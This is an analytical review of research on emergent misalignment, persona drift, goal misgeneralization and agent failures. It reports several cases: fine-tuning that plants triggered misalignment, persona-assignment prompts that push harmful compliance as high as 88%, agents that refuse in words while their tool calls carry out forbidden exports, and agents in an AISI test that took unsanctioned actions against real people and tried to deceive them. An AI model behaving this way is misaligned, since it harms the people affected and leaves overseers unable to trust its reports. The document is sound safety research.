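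Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

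Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations made the effect stronger. The table shows the rates on the standard questions when the model had a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to format its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

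Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Wang and colleagues had found mild misalignment at 75%, but they had diluted the insecure code with secure code. In the newer experiment, the good data looked nothing like the bad data, so the model could easily learn to treat the two situations differently.

This outcome is consistent with shard theory. The bad training seems to have added a drive that becomes active in certain contexts, while the older drives still govern the model's behaviour elsewhere. But when the trigger is present, the model misbehaves on many subjects, most of them unrelated to fish or code, so many of its good drives still fail together in those contexts.

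The evidence on quick recovery has the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues took models misaligned by training on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still be misaligned when a prompt contained cues from coding. A recovery after 120 examples may also be incomplete in untested situations. Secure code might work better than conversation because it retrains the model in the context where it became misaligned.

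Even the teaching-material control now seems to produce some misalignment. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational, showed significant misalignment when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. The harmless framing had kept the misalignment from appearing in most situations but had not removed it.

Prompts that excuse bad behavior during training can become triggers too. One GPT-4.1 model was trained to give false answers under a system prompt that asked for obviously wrong ones. Afterward, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned with that prompt and none were without a system prompt. A harmless prompt that asked for obvious answers, in mostly the same words, still produced 2.4% misaligned answers. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them.

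As the share of insecure code grew, the average rate of misalignment under the Python instruction rose steadily, which looks like soft failure. But on some individual questions, misalignment appeared abruptly once the share passed a threshold. On others, including one in which the model was offered a single wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with six random starting points at three of the mixtures and concluded that chance didn't explain the peaks.

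## Whether one shared internal representation carries the change

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly on many subjects, yet training it on a little good data often restores most of its good behavior. Both results would make sense if many drives depended on one internal signal, and the narrow fine-tuning changed that signal but left the drives in place.

To make this more precise, let *a* measure how far a model's activations point toward the helpful assistant and away from a malicious character. Suppose the strength of drive *i* is

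*s*ᵢ = *o*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*a*

where *o*ᵢ is the strength the drive has in any character, and *w*ᵢ is how much it depends on the character. Give a drive toward honesty *o* = 1 and *w* = 3, and a drive toward protecting privacy *o* = 3 and *w* = 1. When *a* is 1, both have a strength of 4. If fine-tuning moves *a* to −1, the honesty drive falls to −2, which means that it now favors lying, while the privacy drive only falls to 2.

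One change can reverse all of a model's drives if most of them resemble this honesty drive, but if most resemble the privacy drive, they lose some strength and keep working. Nobody can yet measure *o* and *w* for real drives, but researchers can look for a signal like *a*, change it, and see which behavior changes.

### Finding a direction and testing it

Researchers can find a direction *v* by subtracting a model's average activations during good answers from its average activations during bad ones. Lu and colleagues also subtracted averages to find a direction for the assistant persona. Finding *v* proves little on its own, because good and bad answers may also differ in length or tone.

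Researchers therefore change the activations *h* directly. They can add the direction *v*, which gives *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets how much is added, or remove the component along *v*, which gives *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* if *v* has length 1. If adding the direction makes a well-behaved model misbehave, the direction is enough to cause the misbehavior. If removing it from a misbehaving model restores good behavior, the misbehavior depended on it. A fair test repeats both steps with random directions, since any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

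Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o with a finer tool, a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites GPT-4o's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, chosen from a list of 2.1 million. The autoencoder learned these features from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text.

They measured each feature on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then added these features to the original GPT-4o one at a time, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

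The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and very active on chat prompts that try to get around a model's rules by assigning it a character. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Morally questionable characters, including a "bad boy" persona, also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that learned bad conduct from rewards.

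Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and the features did not all have the same effects. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for satire caused factual errors. When the researchers profiled the fine-tuned models by type of misbehavior, no model's profile matched that of any single feature. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in the sarcasm features, and those trained on subtly wrong advice showed more in a feature for understatement. So the training seems to have changed a small group of related features, in proportions that depended on the data.

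How researchers choose features also affects what they find. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers applied the same comparison to several subjects and took the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each. They then chose among these by hand, favoring rising features whose descriptions mentioned things like deception or toxic content, and falling features that concerned refusal, safety guidance or empathy. This kind of search can show that persona features matter, but it is a poor way to measure how much of the change ran through features that nobody selected.

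The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when bad answers made up only 5% of the training data, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. A developer monitoring this feature would have noticed a change that testing the answers alone would have missed.

### Why a general change may be easier to learn

Wang and colleagues also summarize 2025 work by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner (not the Alex Turner of shard theory) and others, who found a direction in a model's activations by subtracting averages. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from many different misaligned models improved their behavior, even though it came from only one of them. Different kinds of bad training had apparently produced much the same internal change.

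Such convergence needs explaining, because a model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. Training lowers the loss, which for a language model is small when the model gives high probability to the words in its training examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that a malicious persona learned in pretraining already makes bad advice more probable, so strengthening that persona lowers the loss. Strengthening it also makes the persona's other behavior more probable.

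The narrow alternative requires the model to do more than give bad advice on medical questions. It must also recognise which questions are medical and answer all others as before. If the training data contain only medical questions, preserving the other answers does not lower the training loss, because no example penalises a model that also gives bad advice about money. In a second study, from 2026, Soligo and her colleagues argued that the general change is easier to learn and, as later researchers describe their result, that it reaches a lower loss.

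Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested whether a model with more room to change would learn the narrow version. Developers often train a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The rank of this addition is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When they trained all the weights on the same data, it was about 0.3%.

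They interpret this as a matter of capacity. A low-rank addition has too little room for a separate mechanism that writes insecure code, so training uses the persona the model already has. With more room, training can build the separate mechanism. If they are right, how tightly a model's drives are coupled depends on how it is trained, and the same model and data can produce either a broad failure or a narrow one.

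But capacity can't be the whole explanation. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, the rate of misaligned answers was about 2% or less at every rank, so a higher rank had little to reduce. And when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32B model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned.

Training on extreme sports advice, which scored highest for open harm, led to misaligned answers only 6.4% of the time, so open harm alone doesn't explain why medical advice was worse. Drake and Eberstadt think the effect depends on how close the training task already is to broad misalignment inside the model. They reached this explanation largely by ruling out simpler ones, so it still needs a direct test.

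### A subspace that exists before the bad training

Most of these directions came from models that were already misaligned, so they might be a by-product of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, avoids this problem because Nadaf looked for the shared representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning.

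Nadaf first had the model write answers under a neutral prompt. He then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer's wording was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. He repeated this for four subjects, including code and sports, and for each he kept the four main directions of difference as a persona subspace within the model's 5,120-dimensional activations.

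The four subspaces overlapped heavily. On a scale where 0 means two subspaces are at right angles and 1 means they coincide, their average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Writing style alone does not explain this, because a comparable subspace for style had an overlap of only 0.18 with the shared persona subspace.

Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. Without this removal, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. With it, none of the 2,100 sampled answers was misaligned. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.

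He also tested the reverse by adding the subspace to the original model, which had received no bad training. At five increasing doses, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the responses were coherent. The highest dose made the model more misaligned than the fine-tuning had. Adding a random direction at the same strength caused no misalignment.

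Together, the two results are strong evidence that this subspace can cause broad misalignment in this model. The model's behavior also worsened in steps as the dose rose, which shows that a shared cause need not produce an all-or-nothing failure.

### Repairs that come too late

Blocking the subspace worked much less well once the model was already misaligned. When Nadaf removed it while such a model wrote its answers, misalignment fell by only 36%. The remaining misalignment might not depend on the subspace, or removing it at that stage might be a weaker intervention.

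He also tried three ways of editing the disposition out of the weights, and none succeeded. In one, he subtracted the part of the fine-tuning's weight change that matched the persona subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it had no useful effect. In another, he altered the weights that write into the subspace, then added the persona signal back in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the disposition, the model should have needed a larger dose to shift toward misaligned answers. But the original dose was enough, and about 97% of the persona signal had formed again in the subspace he had cleared.

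Blocking weight updates along the subspace during training also failed, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. Training seems to store the disposition mostly in different directions from the ones where it appears when the model runs. All three edits relied on the same rough translation between these two sets of directions, so edits using a better translation might still work. Nadaf judged the edits by the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers written in advance, not by sampling new answers.

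This weakens the hope for soft failure, because a developer can know which shared signal has gone wrong and still be unable to repair it by editing the weights directly. Further training on good examples has worked better. Models trained on insecure code recovered quickly this way, although some of those recoveries held only in familiar contexts.

### How far one 14B model can take us

The most serious problem with Nadaf's blocking experiment is that the block also removed the behavior the training was meant to teach. The model gave the bad advice it had learned on about 90% of the relevant questions without the block, and on none of them with it. The block may therefore have kept the damage from spreading only because it stopped the model from learning to play any bad character on any subject, including the one it was trained on. Nadaf acknowledges this but did not run the tests that would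 show whether it happened.

The injection experiment doesn't have this problem, because it involved no training. But all the results come from one model and one author, and broad misalignment is usually weak in a model of this size. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code was presented as educational. The original study, by contrast, found more misalignment with the insecure code. Since Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already learned to be an assistant, we also can't tell whether pretraining created it.

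Drake and Eberstadt provide a partial check, with much smaller effects. They took a persona direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another version that shared only its pretraining. This led to misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a persona direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice only reduced misalignment from about 21% to 10%. Removing it from every layer reduced the rate to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent.

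The transplant was a harder test than Nadaf's injection because the direction came from a different model. It also used one direction where Nadaf used several, and Drake and Eberstadt counted incoherent answers as not misaligned. The 2.83% and 45.4% results could therefore both be right, and the largest effect on record may depend heavily on the model and the method.

The two studies disagree more directly about how much of the representation is shared. Nadaf compared how three kinds of bad advice had moved the model's activations and found almost the same direction each time, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions that separated misaligned from aligned answers. They corrected for activations varying far more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. The correction lowered the similarity between the financial and sports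 directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The closest pair, code and medicine, reached 0.27, while repeated training on code alone gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

When Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction for code from the model trained on bad medical advice, the model stayed misaligned. This fits the picture of mostly separate directions but conflicts with the earlier report that a direction from one misaligned model could improve many others. Perhaps the persona has one part that all subjects share and other parts specific to each subject, in proportions that differ between models. If so, a developer who monitored only one direction would catch some failures and miss others.

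### Do the characters blur together?

Another possibility is that bad fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared four large models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and on secure code. Each version played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and in each role answered 30 questions about moral views ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

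The models' answers became more extreme after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also contradicted themselves more often when they answered the same question in the same role. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

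The two kinds of training differed more clearly in how far the unstable answers varied. About two thirds of them varied by only one point on the scale after training on secure code, while 49% to 74%, depending on the model, varied by two or more points after training on insecure code. None of the four models did clearly worse on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable.

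Costa and Vicente then looked inside Qwen3-235B. They measured how many directions the model effectively used to distinguish 1,000 personas, using the participation ratio

*PR* = (Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ²

where *λ*ᵢ is the amount of variation along direction *i*. If two directions vary equally, the ratio is 2. If one varies nine times as much as the other, it is about 1.2. At the model's last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than before it, and most of that decline went beyond what secure code caused. But averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only about half a percentage point.

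A shift of every persona in the same direction would leave this ratio unchanged, so something else must also have happened at the last layer. But there is little evidence of a general collapse. A study by another group measured the participation ratio in smaller misaligned models and found that it increased in all of them, and also in models whose fine-tuning had caused no misalignment. Most of the movement was a single shift shared by all the personas, which also appeared in a well-behaved model. Misalignment was greater where the assistant had moved further than the other personas, but only the Qwen models were numerous enough for a meaningful statistical test.

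If fine-tuning only selects the wrong character, the good drives remain and a small correction can reactivate them. If it blurs the characters together, the model has lost part of what determined when its drives act, and repair should take longer. A recovery after 120 examples of secure code fits the first account better. But both accounts could be true, as Costa and Vicente point out. A model that passes ordinary tests again might still be worse at staying in character.

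### Can training loosen the coupling?

If a change of persona can disable many drives, developers might try to make the persona harder to change. One group of researchers tested this with 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained to have a particular character trait, such as being loving, humorous or poetic. The character training covered a wide range of situations and included examples in which the model reflected on its own conduct. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on bad medical, financial and sports advice and asked it unrelated questions.

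Without character training, 7.0% of 1,200 answers were severely misaligned. All 11 characters reduced this rate, and the humorous one reduced it the most, to 4.4%. The researchers also tracked how far each model's activations moved in the direction the ordinary model had taken as it became misaligned. A version trained to be good moved more slowly and stopped sooner. This result is not decisive, because a model with a different starting point could become misaligned in a different direction and would still appear to have moved less.

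Readers of the work suggested a simpler explanation, that any earlier fine-tuning might make a model slower to change, whatever it taught. The work lacked a control model fine-tuned for just as long on neutral material. The objection is stronger because being poetic or mathematical has no obvious connection with resisting bad advice, and even a character built around covert manipulation gave some protection. The researchers agreed that they needed this control and planned to train a character with bland traits, such as reading a message before replying to it.

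They had also written new characters to be especially resistant, with traits such as telling different kinds of messages apart. The best of these reduced severe misalignment to 3.8%. That is roughly nine bad answers out of only about 240, where the ordinary rate would have produced 17, and a reader noted that the difference was not statistically significant. Another new character did slightly worse than no character training.

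On Llama 3.1 8B, most of the original characters also protected the model, but training it to be sarcastic made it far more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues' sarcasm features may explain this. Blatantly bad advice resembles sarcasm, so a model well practised in sarcasm may shift easily to giving bad advice. The worst answers from the sarcastic Llama were full of stock sneers, which fits this explanation. Sarcasm did no such harm on Qwen, where the worst answers were often not very sarcastic. A developer therefore can't assume that strengthening a character will help, even when the same training has worked on another model.

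Pushing against the persona direction during training can also backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a 7B model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Random directions caused no increase. Their explanation is that when the experimenter keeps subtracting the persona signal, the model learns to produce more of it to fit the bad examples, and the surplus remains when the subtraction stops. Setting the signal to zero, as Nadaf did, gives training less to compensate for. He reports that Drake and Eberstadt also tried this on two other sizes of model and that misalignment fell in both.

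All these methods try to keep *a* in the equation for a drive's strength from changing, but they don't reduce *w*, the amount by which each drive depends on *a*. A model with a sturdier persona would face fewer shared failures, but anything strong enough to change the persona would still affect all the drives that depend on it. To reduce *w*, training would have to make the model honest or cautious in many characters, including unpleasant ones. Nadaf suggests something close to this, which is to change the pretraining data so that bad conduct on one subject is weaker evidence of bad conduct on others. He didn't test it, and it would be hard to do because human writers who behave badly on one subject often behave badly on others.

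### Separate drives with a common route to failure

A direction that changes conduct on many subjects doesn't prove that a model has only one drive, or one overall setting between good and evil. Separate parts can depend on the same input, as when one blocked pipe disables two pressure sensors. When researchers change *a* and many behaviors change, they learn that *w* is large for the drives behind those behaviors, but not that *o* is zero or that one mechanism produces all the behaviors.

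To find out whether the drives are separate, researchers would have to hold the persona signal steady and interfere with one behavior at a time. Some existing work comes close. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and others also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' own study of GPT-4o, a deception feature was one of the most effective at making the model confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have, while the toxic persona feature didn't increase this behavior. So at least some forms of bad conduct have their own internal causes alongside the shared one, and the same may be true of good conduct.

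Premise 1 of the argument for soft failure, that a model has many drives, could still be true given these findings. But they weaken premise 3, that a disturbance disables only some of those drives. If ten drives toward honesty all rely on the model being in its assistant persona, they are poor backups for one another, because fine-tuning that changes the persona can disrupt all ten.

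## What happens when only the situation changes

A defender of the argument for soft failure could reject most of the evidence from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the drives themselves. It adjusts the weights until the bad examples become probable, whereas an unfamiliar situation leaves the drives as they were. Such a situation would have to fail to trigger a great many good drives at once before the model had none active. On this view, emergent misalignment shows only that bad training can make a model's values worse.

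The reply gives up part of the original claim, because Turner's candy example involves deleting and reweighting subshards, which changes the mind rather than its surroundings. It also assumes that a situation can't affect what the drives share, but the persona signal *a* depends on the text a model reads as well as on its weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in susceptible models, harmful answers in a prompt can produce broad misalignment if the prompt presents them as behavior to continue. The reply therefore needs to be tested on models whose weights stay fixed.

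### The agent that ran past the coin

In a well-known early experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

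Counting how often the agent got the coin understates the failure. In a version of the experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character running right often bumps into the coin. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

One change took the agent's pursuit of the coin from apparently perfect to almost nothing. This is a hard failure of a single drive. The drive toward the right-hand end worked as well as before, and the agent had no effective second drive to turn it back toward the coin.

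The coin experiment is a weak test of many drives, though, because the training gave the agent no reason to learn more than one. Running right and running to the coin earned the same reward, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

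Language models train on far more varied material than the CoinRun agent did, so we shouldn't expect them to be as brittle. But a value may still lack a backup wherever training never separated it from an easier substitute. For example, if pleasing users and helping them always earned the same reward, a model could have learned either.

The CoinRun agent also had a critic, a part that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same training, so a single gap in the training data caused both errors.

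A new situation can also cause a gentler failure, by upsetting the balance between two drives without eliminating either. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still opened chests, but it first went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

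### Drift in conversation

For language models, the closest match is persona drift, in which a conversation moves a model away from its usual character. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns between simulated users and three open models. The models stayed close to the assistant persona while they helped with coding and writing. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was trying to make them break their rules.

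To measure the danger, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. Models whose first answer lay further from the assistant end complied more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon complied more often. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so leaving the assistant persona seems to remove a protection but does not always make the model harmful.

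Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. Without one, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of harmful requests, which covered 44 categories of harm. When a prompt told them to play a character likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. If a short text can overcome a model's good conduct on so many subjects, its good drives aren't failing independently, though Turner doesn't require an AI's values to withstand every attack. Keeping activations within their normal range along the assistant direction cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, so much of the effect, but not all, seems to depend on that one direction.

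The defender is right that the drives can come back. The content of a user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next answer, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. So the model's position depends mostly on what it was just asked. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B was playing an insider-trading broker and giving unethical advice. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back toward the assistant role, and it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

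But this recovery depends on the user changing the subject, which a person in distress has little reason to do. In another simulated conversation, Qwen promised constant companionship to a user who was cutting off everyone else, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. It apparently stayed warm but misjudged what would help the user.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextEcho* that longer sessions generally don't cause more drift. They collected 57 real sessions, most of them programming work with AI agents. At several points in each session, they copied the conversation and asked the model something unrelated, such as its favorite programming language. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" deep in a session. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the assistant's usual manner. Drift is the difference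 between a model's score after meaningless filler text and its score after a real session of the same length.

Of 23 models tested on one session of 9,643 steps, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly drifted, so newer models aren't uniformly steadier. The drift was often present at the first point measured and did not build up afterwards. One short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models, though other interruptions worked about as well in some tests.

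These scores measure tone and stated preferences, not harm, and they depend on which model is the judge. Over all 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed about whether the average drift was positive. There is better evidence about the shape of the change, which looks like an early step followed by a plateau. If we use session length as the size of the disturbance, *d*, good conduct doesn't decline gradually as *d* grows. The content of a conversation seems to matter more than its length.

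### Following one goal or the other

Another experiment with fixed weights is relevant to how competing drives combine, although it tested goals set by a prompt, not values from training. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed a simulated investment fund. They were told to maximise profit, but other messages urged them to prefer companies with low emissions. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. In an earlier study of this kind of drift, *Technical Report* (2025), every agent drifted to some degree.

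The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, continued to pursue the wrong goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right one. A model that withstands one unusual situation can therefore fail in another that looks only slightly different.

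In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the instructed goal partway through a run. The models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. We would expect this if the stronger side always wins, which is the rule that makes a decline abrupt. But in a different test, several models put new money into the right stocks yet failed to sell the wrong ones they already held, so their conduct was partly good.

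### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers often check a model's values by reading its answers, but many models now also act by calling tools that search records or move money. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared models with and without tools in 1,500 scenarios about financial transactions. Two models obeyed every rule when they could only write text, but broke the rules in up to 85% of cases when they had tools, even though the prompts and rules were the same.

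A model's words and tool calls can conflict even within a single run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in areas such as medicine, law and finance. All six sometimes refused a harmful request in words while their tool calls carried it out. One model said it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also queried the clinical data and exported a document it was supposed to leave alone.

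A third of the 17,420 runs used a prompt that told the model to check whether each action was authorised, and 219 of these contradictions still occurred in those runs. The wording of the prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive.

Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal from the model's final message, after its tool calls had ended, so some of the contradictions may come from models that fetched the records and then declined to share them. In those cases a good drive became active, but too late to prevent the forbidden call.

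Both studies count against the defender's reply, because the weights were the same in both settings. If a drive against misusing private data worked equally well in speech and action, adding tools would make little difference. Tools may matter because safety training, much of which consists of conversations, ties some good drives to answering a person. Charles Foster's caution about drives that fail to activate in a new context would then apply to a very common change of context. A surviving drive to refuse in words is a poor backup for one that governs actions, and it may mislead a developer who reads only the words. Misalignment that appears only behind a trigger can mislead a developer in the same way.

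### Ten runs out of 122

A case from July 2026 shows how uneven such failures can be. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, gave several models the same cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The other 112 runs contained no such action.

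These failures occurred in few runs, but they were serious, and some involved attempts to deceive real people. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

The failures were also concentrated: the 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, but would have affected about 18 if they had been spread at random. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they weren't 19 separate lapses. An average over all the models would hide the difference between Claude Mythos 5, which took 17 of the actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs.

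The test conditions were unusual, so the 8% rate is weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led an agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI also can't say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

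We also can't tell from the counts which drives failed. A drive against deceiving people may have stayed inactive because the agent thought the situation was an exercise. It may have been active but weaker than the drive to finish the task, or training may never have produced one that applied to this sort of work. The 112 uneventful runs are just as hard to interpret, because an agent that never considered a forbidden action would behave the same way as one whose good drives stopped it from taking one.

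## Whether the surviving drives still protect anything once the system plans and reflects

A disturbance may leave several of a model's good drives working. Whether they still protect anything depends partly on how the system uses them. A capable agent compares many plans before it acts, and may also think about its own values and revise them.

### The objection from search

Turner himself describes the main danger, the optimizer's curse. An agent's rating of a plan always contains some error. When the agent picks the plan with the highest rating, it tends to pick one it has overrated, and this tendency grows with the number of plans it considers.

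He illustrates this with the boy who cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. The boy works hard at first. Then he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher, which slightly raises her ratings of plans that keep him near the teacher. Once he is far cleverer than she is, he discovers that she would give a rating of ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine, to a plan to write certain strange marks on a blackboard with his head tilted at a particular angle.

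Drives that survive a disturbance could fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent has the three drives against defrauding pensioners from the earlier example and is looking for ways to raise money. If each working drive independently rules out 90% of harmful plans, a harmful plan gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If a disturbance disables one drive, it gets past the other two with probability 0.01.

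Suppose also that harmful plans score highest, so the agent carries one out whenever any gets past the drives. If it considers *N* harmful plans and each independently gets past with probability *p*, the chance that it carries one out is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Harmful plans considered | Three drives working | Two drives working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
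| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Losing one drive has about the same effect as considering ten times as many harmful plans. A developer who tested the damaged agent with one bad suggestion at a time would find it safe 99% of the time, but it would almost certainly do harm after a long search.

By the same calculation, each extra independent drive would let the agent consider ten times as many harmful plans at the same risk. But this works only if the drives have different blind spots. If one harmful plan in a thousand gets past every drive because they all rely on the same mistaken idea of fraud, the risk from 1,000 harmful plans is at least 63%, however many drives there are.

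### Turner's two replies

Turner first replies that an agent's values steer its search but are not what the search tries to maximise. The drives of a person who values candy influence which plans come to mind and which ones they pursue, but the person isn't trying to maximise an inner candy score. Turner agrees that an agent that did maximise the activity of its own diamond drive would probably end up with something that activated the drive but wasn't diamonds.

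Turner sketches a different kind of planner. It starts with no plan, generates five possible changes, and accepts the first one it predicts will yield more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. This planner never ranks every plan it could generate, and Turner expects the plans it does consider to be far from the ones that would fool it most.

In the three-drive example, this would mean fewer harmful plans on the list. If the agent considers 1,000 plans and about one is harmful, two working drives keep the risk near 1%. But a drive can't steer the search after a disturbance disables it. If losing the third drive also raises the number of harmful plans from one to ten, the risk is about 10%.

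The second reply concerns agents that can think about their own thinking. An AI that values diamonds might consider searching through plans that involve simulating a hostile superintelligence, which could trick it into believing that a useless plan produces many diamonds. Turner argues that a reflective AI would predict this, see that being tricked doesn't produce diamonds, and spend its time on better ways of making them.

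He doesn't claim that such an agent avoids all errors. He might reject a good research direction because he was grumpy when he considered it, and he expects to make a serious mistake of this sort occasionally. He doesn't expect to die from one, because he isn't looking for the plans that would mislead him most. He didn't yet have a satisfactory step-by-step description of a reflective planner, but he pointed out that people are effective reflective planners.

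Turner claims that an agent protects the values that are active at the time. If so, this protection is of limited help after a disturbance. An agent whose drive toward honesty no longer works has less reason to avoid a line of thought that ends in a lie. It may protect its remaining values carefully, including any that the disturbance distorted.

### Who decides what counts as being fooled?

Byrnes replied that the agent judges plans by its own version of a value. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an AI to want them too, but the AI's concept of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The AI may find an unusual way to make a great many things that fit its concept but not the programmer's. It would consider this an excellent idea, even though the programmer would see it as an exploit. Byrnes says this conflict between the AI and the programmer is easy to overlook because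 Turner's account leaves the programmer out.

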